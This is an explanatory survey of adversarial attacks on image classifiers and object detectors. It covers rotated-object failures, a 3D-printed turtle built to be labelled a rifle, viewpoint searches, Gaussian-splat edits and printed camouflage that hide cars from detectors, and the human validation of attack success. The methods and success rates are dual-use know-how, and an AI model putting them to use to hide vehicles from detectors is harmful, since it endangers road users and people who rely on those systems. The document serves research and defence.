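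These results support the claim that people can recognise objects in poses that a classifier gets wrong. They don't validate the 97% figure, because here the objects weren't shown at random distances or at the edge of the frame, and people had two names to choose from. Someone who can't make out a stretcher on its end may still see that it isn't a matchstick, the label the networks gave it.

People also needed time to recognize rotated objects. Their accuracy was 88.4% when the picture disappeared after 150 milliseconds, but fell to 69.8%, close to that of the networks, when it disappeared after 40. The networks' mistakes tended to come from a detail, such as stretcher legs that look like matches, while the hurried viewers went by the overall shape and confused a jellyfish with a lampshade.

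Vision-language models varied widely on the rotated pictures:

| Viewer | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

By 2024 at least two models almost matched people on this test, but Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell why. Unlike the ordinary classifiers, these models could compare the picture with both names before they answered, and Google may have trained them on more rotated objects. The 3D models were also available online, so Gemini might have seen them in training.

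### Tests of newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test related skills rather than whether models can name rotated objects. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), recent vision models typically performed worse as the camera moved away from the reference views they had been given. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) measures how well a model combines several views of a scene. In its main 3D test, GPT-4o scored 2.0% and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.3%, where guessing would give 3.7%.

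*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares models with people on 13 tasks. People scored 76.7% on two of them, while the best frontier systems scored 37% and 31%. Models did better than people only on tasks with two possible answers. Ollikka and colleagues' test also had two possible answers, which may have raised the models' scores. *Ultimate3D* (2026) tests whether models can tell which way an object faces and where the camera is. A smaller model with special training did better on this test than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model can fail such a question and still name the object, so these results don't show that current models would misidentify a bus on its side.

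*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) uses the method closest to that of Alcorn and colleagues. Its programs build scenes from 13 to 69 numbers that set the layout, lighting, shapes and poses. The search draws a batch of scenes from a normal distribution, measures the model's error on each, and shifts the distribution towards those with the largest errors. It found severe failures in current foundation models on tasks such as marking which pixels belong to a chair or locating a person's joints.

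They also dealt with the label problem in advance. The worst case means little if nobody could interpret the picture, so their programs never place a chair where only its legs would show, and they left out upside-down human poses. These rules remove some of the unfair pictures that random sampling produces, but they also exclude upside-down poses, the kind on which Alcorn and colleagues' classifier failed.

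## Objects and scenes built to fool a camera from many angles

An attacker who leaves an object somewhere can't choose where the next camera will be, so the object has to fool the classifier from most directions, not just in a single pose like those found by the searches in the previous section. A renderer can show the object from any direction before it is made, so the attacker can adjust the design until it works. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier usually labels as a rifle.

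### A turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle

A perturbation computed for one picture often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye and colleagues therefore put these changes into the search itself, a method they call expectation over transformation. Let $u$ be the colours painted on the object (its texture) and $u_0$ the original colours. Let $t$ be one random choice of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise, and $r_t(u)$ the picture that results. For a wrong class $\tilde y$, the attacker looks for

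$$\max_u\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\log f(\tilde y \mid r_t(u)) \;-\; \lambda\, d(r_t(u),\, r_t(u_0))\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_t$ means the average over all the random choices. The first term is high when the classifier is confident in the wrong class. The second term, $d$, measures how different the image looks from a picture of the object in its original colours, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this difference.

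No program can average over every possible view, so it draws a few at each step. Suppose it draws three views of the turtle, and the classifier's confidence in "rifle" is 50% from the front, 20% from above and 1% from behind. The average logarithm is −2.30. A small change to the texture then moves the confidences to 45%, 30% and 5%, which raises the average to −1.67. The change is worth making even though it makes the front view slightly worse. The logarithm gives most weight to the views where the attack is failing. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.69 to a view's score, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.02. The program draws other views at the next step, so the texture can't be tuned to just these three. The real search used 40 views per step, at least eight of them new.

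The gradient is easy to compute because the shape stays fixed. For a given view and lighting, each pixel shows a weighted mixture of texture points plus a constant, so

$$r_t(u) = M_t u + b_t,$$

where $M_t$ records which texture points each pixel shows. The gradient for the texture is the gradient for the pixels multiplied by the transpose of $M_t$. Nothing moves an edge, so the problem that made the differentiable renderer in the pose search slow and noisy doesn't arise. An ordinary renderer is enough if the attacker can modify it to output $M_t$. The attacker does need white-box access to the classifier, which was Inception-v3.

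In simulation, Athalye and colleagues made 20 textures for each of ten 3D models, each meant to make a classifier see a randomly chosen wrong class. They tested each of the 200 textures in 100 random poses. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong class in 83.4% of the poses and the right class in 1.1%. The results varied between objects, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points.

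In tests by Athalye and colleagues, the classifier was right in 68.8% of random poses when the objects had their original textures. In the pose experiments of Alcorn and colleagues, the same type of network was right in only about 3% of random poses for the median object. Both groups allowed any rotation, but Athalye and colleagues kept the object near the centre of the image and at an almost constant distance. The comparison is rough because their models included a baseball and an orange, which look alike from all sides, but it suggests that the object's apparent size and position explain much of the low accuracy Alcorn and colleagues found.

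For the printed objects, the team added random brightness, camera noise and colour errors to the simulation, because even good colour 3D printers reproduced colours badly. They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong class | Labelled as that class | Other wrong label | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
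| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier was right in every photograph of the same objects printed in their original colours, so the texture causes the errors. But the viewpoints weren't a random sample, and two objects are too few to show how often such a design still works once printed. When the classifier gave a wrong label other than the chosen one, that label was often related to it, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

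The turtle's texture is an altered version of an existing one. In practice, a colour penalty limits the changes rather than a fixed bound, and some of them are noticeable. But the photographs are not perturbations of any stored image. Each shows the turtle from a new position in new light, and usually no test photograph lies within a small $\varepsilon$ of it. Under the definitions of Song, Kushman and colleagues, such photographs therefore normally count only as unrestricted adversarial examples. Their true label is easier to defend than that of a picture from a GAN, because the object still has the shape of a turtle. Athalye and colleagues rely on the shape and the colour penalty to support the label, and report no test with people.

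Commercial game engines are harder to attack this way, because an attacker usually can't modify them to output $M_t$. In *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) optimised textures in PyTorch3D, a simpler renderer that supplies gradients, and then loaded the objects into the Unity engine. They report that the attacks transfer "to a certain extent". The attacks probably lose some effectiveness because Unity simulates rough and metallic materials, which the simpler renderer doesn't. To keep the changes small, they altered only the parts of the texture that seemed to matter most to the classifier in Unity's pictures. They were concerned about shared virtual worlds where people train and test AI systems, since anyone can copy one malicious object into many scenes.

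### Bad viewpoints of objects that nobody has altered

An attacker who wants to exploit a real object without repainting it needs a digital copy of it. The pose search had used purchased 3D models, which might not match any real object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead made the copy from about 100 photographs of the object, using a neural radiance field (NeRF).

A NeRF is a small network that stores one object or scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it outputs a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$, which is high inside solid things and near zero in air. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours at points along it:

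$$C = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,c_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point, $\alpha_i$ is the opacity of the $i$th stretch of the ray, and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. If the first stretch has an opacity of 0.2 and the second 0.9, their colours contribute 20% and 72% of the pixel, leaving 8% for whatever lies behind them. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the photographs, and the NeRF can then show the object from viewpoints that the photographs don't cover.

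ViewFool describes a viewpoint $v$ by six numbers, three for rotation and three for position. It doesn't look for the single worst viewpoint. It looks for a whole distribution $p$ of bad ones:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[J(f, R(v), y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p),$$

where $R(v)$ is the NeRF's picture, $J$ is the classifier's loss for the true class $y$, and $H$ is the entropy, which rises as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the best solution would shrink to a single point.

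With a real camera, a range of viewpoints is more useful than a single one, because someone holding a phone can't match a viewpoint's six numbers exactly. A viewpoint that works only within half a degree is useless. A range also helps because a NeRF renders its object slightly wrong. A search for one worst picture may settle on a rendering flaw that the real object doesn't share, but such a flaw is unlikely to mislead the classifier across a wide range of angles.

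The formulas above are differentiable, but computing the gradient for a whole 400-by-400 picture would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool therefore draws 50 viewpoints from the current distribution, measures the classifier's loss at each, and shifts the distribution's centre towards those with higher loss. It does this 100 times. The attacker needs only black-box access, as long as the classifier outputs its confidence in the true class.

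Dong and colleagues first tested the method on NeRFs of 100 purchased 3D models. This let them compare each NeRF's picture from the viewpoint at the centre of the distribution with a picture of the original model from the same viewpoint. The table shows how many of these pictures each classifier got wrong.

| Search | ResNet-50, NeRF | ResNet-50, original model | ViT-B/16, NeRF | ViT-B/16, original model |
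|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without entropy term | 96% | 87% | 91% | 77% |
| With entropy term | 98% | 91% | 92% | 88% |

The entropy term helped most where the attack had to carry over to the original model, as expected from the argument. The gain was four objects out of 100 for ResNet-50 and eleven for the transformer. The term also made the distribution much wider, raising the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6° to 21.6° for ResNet-50.

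ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 misclassified about 20% of the ordinary views used to train the NeRFs. Viewpoints drawn from ViewFool's distributions raised their error rates to 88.8% and 82.1%, respectively, while random viewpoints within the same limits raised them to 54.0% and 47.5%. The search therefore finds views that cause more errors than random ones, but much of the increase in error comes from leaving the ordinary viewpoints. Changing only the camera's position, with its angles fixed, had much less effect than rotating it.

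The test with a real camera used eight objects on white paper, including a school bus, two warplanes, a pineapple and a shoe. For each object, the team filmed around the viewpoint that ViewFool had chosen and gave 100 frames of the video to ResNet-50. For seven of the objects, it misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames, labeling the school bus a harmonica and the pineapple a plate. It misclassified no frames of the eighth, an orange, which has no unusual side. The frames of one video look much alike, so this is closer to seven successes in eight attempts than to several hundred successes. The attack also worked on four more objects without the white paper, among them a street sign and a traffic light outdoors.

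Dong and colleagues limited the angles so that people could still recognise the objects, but they calculated their success rates only from the classifier's answers. As with the rotated bus, the validated success rate is unknown.

### Which classifiers cope better with odd viewpoints

Viewpoints found by attacking one classifier also caused errors in others. The table gives the errors of seven classifiers on viewpoints from the distributions found by attacking either a convolutional network or a transformer.

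| Classifier | Type | Found against ResNet-50 | Found against ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 86.5% | 82.8% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 82.6% | 74.9% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| Mixer-B | Neither | 90.4% | 85.7% |

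The transformers did better in both columns. Their lead in the first column seems to be real for these models, and not a result of choosing viewpoints to mislead a convolutional network, because it barely shrinks when the search attacks a transformer instead. Better training, rather than the architecture, may explain the lead.

Dong and colleagues used the viewpoints they found by attacking ResNet-50 to build a test set called ImageNet-V, which has 100 pictures of each of the 100 objects on a white background. They ran 40 classifiers on it. Most were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary views of these objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a very large transformer that had first learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones in the same family. Adversarial training against small perturbations didn't produce good results.

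Ruan (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, notes that ViewFool's distribution of viewpoints has a single peak, so it misses some of the views that fool a classifier when an object has several separate groups of them. The search was also too slow to be practical for training classifiers to withstand such views.

### Colour that depends on where the viewer stands

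Gaussian splatting is a faster way to build a scene from photographs. It represents the scene as a large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs, called splats or Gaussians. Each blob has a centre $\mu$, a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes its size, stretch and orientation, and an opacity. It is densest at the centre and fades outwards as

$$g(p) = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (p-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(p-\mu)\big)$$

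for a point $p$ in space. The renderer projects the blobs onto the picture and mixes their colours from front to back, in the same way as a NeRF mixes the points along a ray.

Real surfaces can look different from different sides, for instance because they reflect the sky. A blob therefore stores a formula for its colour instead of a fixed colour:

$$c(d) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} c_k\,Y_k(d),$$

where $d$ is the viewing direction and the $Y_k$ are fixed functions called spherical harmonics. One of them is constant, three change steadily from one side of the blob to the other, and five vary more finely. With nine coefficients for each of red, green and blue, a blob has 27 numbers for colour.

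An attacker can use the same formula to give an object two appearances. For example, let $h$ be 0 for a camera level with the blob and 1 for a camera directly above it. A blob with red $0.2 + 0.3h$, green $0.6 - 0.1h$ and blue $0.2 + 0.3h$ is green from the side and grey from above. If all the blobs of a green car change this way, the car looks normal from the pavement but blends into the road when a drone films it from above.

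*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on such scenes, CLOAK and DAGGER. The same group later introduced a third in *ComplicitSplat* (2025). All three target object detectors, which, unlike classifiers, can fail by not reporting an object at all.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access to the detector | Detectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
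| CLOAK | The images used to build the scene | None | YOLOv8 |
| DAGGER | The colours in a finished scene file | White-box | Faster R-CNN |
| ComplicitSplat | A finished scene file | None | YOLOv3, v5, v8 and v11, Faster R-CNN, DETR |

CLOAK rendered a car from 210 angles, with its normal paint in 110 images, a road texture in 80 images from above and a stop sign in 20 images from directly behind. A splat scene trained on these images reproduced all three appearances. YOLOv8 detected the car from 80 of the 110 angles with normal paint and missed it from 78 of the 80 overhead angles.

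The study doesn't report how often the detector missed the untouched car from above, so it's unclear how many of the 78 misses the attack caused. In the *ComplicitSplat* experiments, YOLOv8 found three untouched cars in only 30% to 47% of views from above. If it did as badly on this car, more than half of the misses would have happened without any attack.

DAGGER applies projected gradient descent to the colour coefficients of one object's blobs, for viewpoints that the attacker chooses. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the coefficients, not to the pixels, so it doesn't directly limit how visible the change is. In 11 steps, the attack made Faster R-CNN report a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. In other examples, the attack caused the car to be detected as an elephant and a stop sign as a television. Hull and colleagues show that the method can work, but they give no success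 rate over many scenes.

### ComplicitSplat's edits to a downloaded scene

Many people share splat scenes online without the photographs behind them. ComplicitSplat needs only the scene file. The attacker renders about 25 views from the chosen direction and has an image editor, FLUX.2, change the object according to a written instruction. Further training then makes the scene match the edited pictures from that direction and its old appearance from everywhere else:

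$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\!\!\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{chosen}}\!\! L\big(I_\theta(c), \tilde x_c\big) \;+\; \beta\!\!\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{other}}\!\! L\big(I_\theta(c), I_0(c)\big).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the set of the blobs' parameters, $I_\theta(c)$ is the scene viewed from camera $c$, $\tilde x_c$ is the edited picture, and $I_0(c)$ is the original view. The loss $L$ measures the difference between two pictures. Without the second sum, the new appearance spreads to neighbouring views. The whole attack takes about 36 minutes per scene on one Nvidia H200 processor.

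The success rates below count only views in which the detector had found the untouched object, which removes the problem with CLOAK's figures.

| Edit | All six detectors | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to grass | 65.4% | 42.9% (YOLOv3) | 98.0% (YOLOv8) |
| Car to road | 50.7% | 11.1% (YOLOv3) | 100% (YOLOv8) |
| Stop sign to clock | 58.6% | 48.0% (YOLOv3) | 83.8% (Faster R-CNN) |
| Stop sign to football | 40.3% | 19.5% (YOLOv3) | 51.8% (YOLOv11) |

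YOLOv3 resisted every edit better than the other detectors did. It had also found the untouched cars in 126 views, compared with 50 for YOLOv8, so the perfect score against YOLOv8, which makes it look like the weakest detector, came from few detections. Two defences made for splat scenes restored only 6.1% and 2.5% of the lost detections on average, though Hull and colleagues had to rebuild both from their descriptions.

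The detectors may not have been wrong about the pictures. Hull and colleagues describe the change from car to grass as a disappearance, and other edits remove a chair or replace a stop sign with a speed limit sign. If a viewer would also see only grass, then "no car" is correct. In one comparison, all six detectors failed on every edited picture that went into the scene, as one would expect if the editor had removed the object from sight. Edits that kept the car's outline worked less often. The team didn't ask people what they saw, so it is unknown how many of the successes were true adversarial images.

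The attack can do harm either way. A company that tests a drone in a tampered scene believes a car stands where the camera shows a road, so it will draw wrong conclusions from the test. But the flaw is in the scene file, and a better detector wouldn't fix it.

None of the three attacks has been tested with a camera on an altered physical object. Some of ComplicitSplat's scenes come from photographs of real objects, but the attack changes only the digital copies, and Hull and colleagues leave printed versions to later work. Ordinary paint couldn't reproduce the effect, because it doesn't change from green to grey with the viewing angle.

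### One coat of paint for a real car

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses splatting to design camouflage that hides a car from detectors. In an earlier version, the search could give the same spot on the car a different colour for each viewpoint. The result worked on screen, but no single printed pattern could match it. In the new version, each blob stores the surface's colour separately from its roughness, its metallic shine and the direction it faces. The renderer computes the light that the surface reflects, and the attack may change only the surface colour. Separating colour from the other properties also lets the search try the same pattern in different light.

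Lou and colleagues also changed the averaging. They found that several earlier camouflages failed from much the same angles. A plain average can hide this, since success from easy angles makes up for failure from hard ones. R-PGA keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of angle, distance and lighting. It updates the score from the detector's confidence in the car, and picks the next combination to work on with probability

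$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

If the scores were always up to date, this would be the same as minimising $\tau\log\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$, a smooth upper bound on the largest loss $L_i$. But each score is a running average, so it lags behind. The preference for hard views may also be mild. If the scores are confidences between 0 and 1, the team's setting of $\tau = 1$ means the hardest view comes up at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest.

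The attack needs photographs of the car and white-box access to one detector, YOLOv3. The team tested the camouflage on 4,320 pictures from a driving simulator, covering six weather or lighting conditions and distances of 5 to 20 metres. The table gives average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every car with no false alarms and 0 for one that finds none.

| Detector | Plain car | Camouflaged car |
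|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| YOLOX | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| PVT | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| GLIP | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DINO | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The camouflage lowered the average over the first six detectors from 0.63 to 0.07, while the best competing method lowered it to 0.14. The camouflage was much less effective against GLIP and DINO, which Lou and colleagues describe as vision foundation models. These two were better than the older detectors at finding the plain car, and they still found the camouflaged car most of the time.

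To test the patterns with a real camera, the team printed them as stickers and put them on a 1:24 scale model Audi. Average precision was 6.1 percentage points lower than with the best rival pattern. The test shows that the design still works after being printed and photographed, but not how well it would work on a full-sized car in traffic.

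## The bird-or-bicycle contest and the problem of judging made images

Nobody checked the success rates of many of the attacks described so far with people, and the studies that did ask people used different questions and counted the answers differently. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with fixed rules, in which some contestants would submit classifiers and others would try to fool them with any picture they liked. The contest seems never to have got beyond its warm-up, but its rules set out in detail what a defence against such pictures would have to achieve.

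### One confident mistake

Every valid picture in the contest shows either a bird or a bicycle. Brown and colleagues wanted a task on which people can label almost any picture reliably and modern classifiers make no mistakes on ordinary photographs, but which nobody could solve with a hand-written program. A defence $g$ answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It survives if, for every valid picture $x$ that attackers submit,

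$$g(x) \in \{o(x),\ \text{abstain}\},$$

where $o(x)$ is the label that human judges give. One valid picture with the wrong answer defeats the defence, however many others it got right.

A defence that always abstained would meet this condition, so the rules also require a defence to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean photographs correctly. It may abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures. The rules therefore reward a classifier for detecting that a picture is unusual, even if it can't tell what the picture shows. This makes the goal easier to reach, but a classifier could win the prize and still be unable to recognise a bicycle on its side.

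Attackers get the defence's code and weights, so they have white-box access. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) lists photographs, 3D rendering, composites and generative models among the permitted methods.

At least three people judge whether each picture contains a bird, or any depiction of one, and then whether it contains a bicycle. "Definitely yes" also means that the judge is confident no other judge would say no. A picture counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half of the picture, be whole and unobstructed, and be either real or rendered photorealistically. These conditions would remove many doubtful successes, such as rendered vehicles cut off by the edge of the frame. They also exclude a bird riding a bicycle, for which either answer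 would be defensible. The contest is therefore much narrower than Song and colleagues' definition, which covers any realistic image that people can label.

Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days of attacks, and the other half to successful attackers. Brown and colleagues left the amount open. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they found a picture ambiguous, and the board would re-examine every submitted picture before awarding the main prize.

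An appendix estimates how few pictures the usual limit on perturbations covers. If each pixel may change by up to 16 levels, it has at most 32 possible values instead of 256. The neighbourhoods of ImageNet's 40,152 test images then contain at most

$$\frac{40{,}152 \times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}}$$

of all possible pictures with 229 by 229 pixels. The appendix gives the result as about one in $10^{4494}$, but the formula works out at about one in $10^{47354}$. Neither figure is a useful measure of risk, because nearly all possible pictures are noise, which the judges would reject.

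### A warm-up without a contest

Before the contest opened, the organisers invited defences against three fixed attacks. One tried a grid of shifts and rotations. Another, called SPSA, estimated the classifier's gradient from its outputs and used it to make small perturbations. The third, the boundary attack, needed only the labels the classifier chose and searched along the boundary where they change. The first two attacks supplied 1,000 pictures each, and the boundary attack supplied 100.

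The contest's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results as accuracy at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of pictures that a classifier must label rather than abstain on.

| Classifier | Submitted | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
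| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, by Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Brown and colleagues had warned that beating fixed attacks would prove little. To show this, they wrote a defence in a few lines of code that stops SPSA and the boundary attack without improving the classifier. It adds random noise to each picture, which keeps moving the decision boundary that the boundary attack follows. It also rounds the outputs to 0 or 1, which leaves SPSA no slope to measure. The December 2019 entry may be far better than this, but a perfect score on 100 boundary pictures is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the full contest allows no errors.

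In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the repository's last change, and Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, still shows that date. There is no sign that the contest opened or that anyone won a prize, so nobody knows whether a classifier could have lasted the 90 days.

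### A competition that scored picture quality

A 2021 competition on ImageNet did run to the end. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, report 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams. Contestants received photographs that the target classifiers classified correctly and had to alter them so that they were misclassified, without access to the classifiers' internals.

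In the first two stages, a program computed the score:

$$S = 100 \times r \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\text{FID},\,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2(\ell - 0.2)}.$$

Here $r$ is the attack success rate, and FID compares the altered pictures as a set with the originals. The term $\ell$ is the LPIPS distance between each picture and its original, limited to the range 0.2 to 0.7. A distance of 0.2 or less does not lower the score, one of 0.45 lowers it by 29%, and one of 0.7 or more reduces it to zero. Chen and colleagues included LPIPS to stop contestants from submitting pictures they had found online. It also penalises newly generated pictures, which would usually look very different from the originals.

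The ten teams with the best second-stage scores went on to the final, together with ten that the organisers' experts chose from the teams ranked below them. The final used 5,000 new photographs and human scoring. Five people compared each successful picture with its original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. Five people also rated its quality. The final score was

$$\sum_{x \text{ fools the classifier}} S_s(x) \times \frac{S_q(x)}{5},$$

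where $S_s$ is 1 if the majority found the meaning unchanged and 0 otherwise, and $S_q$ is the average quality rating. (The published rating scale gives the best pictures a 1 and the worst a 5. The formula only makes sense the other way round, and the results suggest that the organisers scored it that way.)

| Team | Success, second stage | Program's score | Final human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
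| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had the second-lowest program score of the five but came second with the human judges. The team had made most of its changes in fine detail, which human eyes are less sensitive to. The automatic measures of quality predicted people's preferences poorly.

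Picture quality also outweighed the rate of fooling the classifier in the final. Advers fooled it with 95.5% of its pictures and the winner with about 78%, a rate inferred from the winner's figures. But the winner's successful pictures averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, counting those with a changed meaning as zero, while those of Advers averaged about 1.9.

Despite its name, the competition rewarded slight changes to existing photographs, and the top teams did not make new pictures. The winners used the smallest noise limit, from 4 to 64 levels per pixel value, at which the image also fooled a separate group of classifiers. They titled their 2022 paper *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. Advers tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on limited perturbations because they scored better. The 2018 rules would have given attackers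 no extra credit for a prettier picture or for fooling the same defence a thousand times, and did not penalise them for making an image from scratch.

### Who decides what a picture shows

The two contests also used different voting rules. If, for example, there were only two labels and each judge independently mislabeled one picture in ten, a majority vote of five would be wrong for 0.9% of pictures. Three judges would all agree on the wrong label for only 0.1%, but they would fail to all agree on the right one for 27%.

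Requiring a unanimous vote suits the 2018 contest, because one wrongly accepted picture could make a good defence lose the prize, while an attacker can easily replace a wrongly rejected one. It is less suited to estimating a success rate, because in this example it would discard more than a quarter of the real errors. In practice, judges don't err independently. A badly drawn 0 that looks like a 6 is likely to mislead all of them, however many vote.

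Judges also need a way to reject a picture. If the only choices are the ten digits, someone who sees a meaningless scribble must still pick one, and some scribbles will get the intended label by chance. Song and colleagues therefore offered "N/A" beside the digits, and Brown and colleagues offered "ambiguous / not obvious".

Collecting human votes is slow, so some attacks use a second classifier or a vision-language model as the judge instead, like the model that approves edited photographs in the Adversarial Scenario Attack. In Duan and colleagues' main experiment, such a judge confirmed 81.7% of the cases in which a tested model's answer no longer matched the reference, and the rest did not count as failures. People mostly agreed with the failures it confirmed, but that doesn't show how many real failures it rejected. If the judge and the tested model were trained on similar data, the judge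 may make the same mistakes that the test is meant to find.

### When the generator changes the digit

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared pictures from five programs that search for classifier errors. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations search inside a generative model, and DeepJanus bends the outlines of digits. Each program produced 100 misclassified pictures for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show a 5. For ImageNet, every program except DeepJanus produced 20 misclassified pictures meant to show pizza.

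The study involved 220 crowd workers, with two judging each picture. Each worker chose a class or said that the picture didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella called a picture valid if both workers gave it a class, and left out pictures that only one worker gave a class. They then checked how many of the valid pictures had kept the intended label. The table shows both results.

| Program | MNIST: valid / label kept | SVHN: valid / label kept | ImageNet: valid / label kept |
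|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

A picture can show a valid digit and still not be a classifier error, because it may no longer show the digit in its label. In the clearest case, both workers accepted 67 of Sinvad's 100 pictures as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so only about six of the 100 apparent errors remained. On average across the five programs, 38% of the valid SVHN pictures kept their label.

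DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, yet half of its valid house-number images also lost their label. SVHN pictures are small and blurry and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, so some of the originals may have been hard to read. The study covers only one digit and one food, and the ImageNet results come from 20 pictures per program, with "pizza" among the four answer choices. The ImageNet results are much weaker evidence that labels survive than the SVHN results are that labels can change.

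Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's own training pictures. The network should reconstruct unfamiliar pictures badly, so the validator rejects any picture whose reconstruction error is above a threshold. SelfOracle uses a threshold that would reject only 0.01% of familiar pictures. DAIV uses the threshold that best separates the training pictures from a set of unrelated ones.

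Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which they call a good match. However, a rule that accepts every picture agrees with people at least as often. The last row of the table shows this rule applied to the study's own counts.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accept everything | 96% | 81% | 87% |

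On MNIST and ImageNet, neither validator correctly rejected a single picture. Many of their mistakes on MNIST involved digits that people read easily but whose background wasn't fully black. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including pictures that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. Even a perfect validator of this kind wouldn't solve the label problem, because it would accept a 5 that has turned into a clean 6 as a familiar picture.

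### From a reported rate to an attack's own contribution

An attack's success rate needs two corrections, one for pictures with the wrong label and one for mistakes that would have happened without the attack. In an invented example, an attacker steers a generator towards a classifier's mistakes and makes 1,000 pictures. The classifier gets 900 of them wrong, and people confirm the intended label on 720 of those 900. Without steering, the same generator produces 150 confirmed mistakes per 1,000 pictures.

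| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attack success rate | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Validated success rate | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Confirmed mistakes without the attack | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
| The attack's own contribution | 72% − 15% | 57 percentage points |

The subtraction is fair only if both sets of pictures have the same mix of classes and the same people judge them under the same rules. The judges also shouldn't know which set a picture comes from. With 1,000 pictures in each set, the 57-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. With only 100 in each, the margin is about 11 points, so a small user study can't show which of two similarly strong attacks is stronger.

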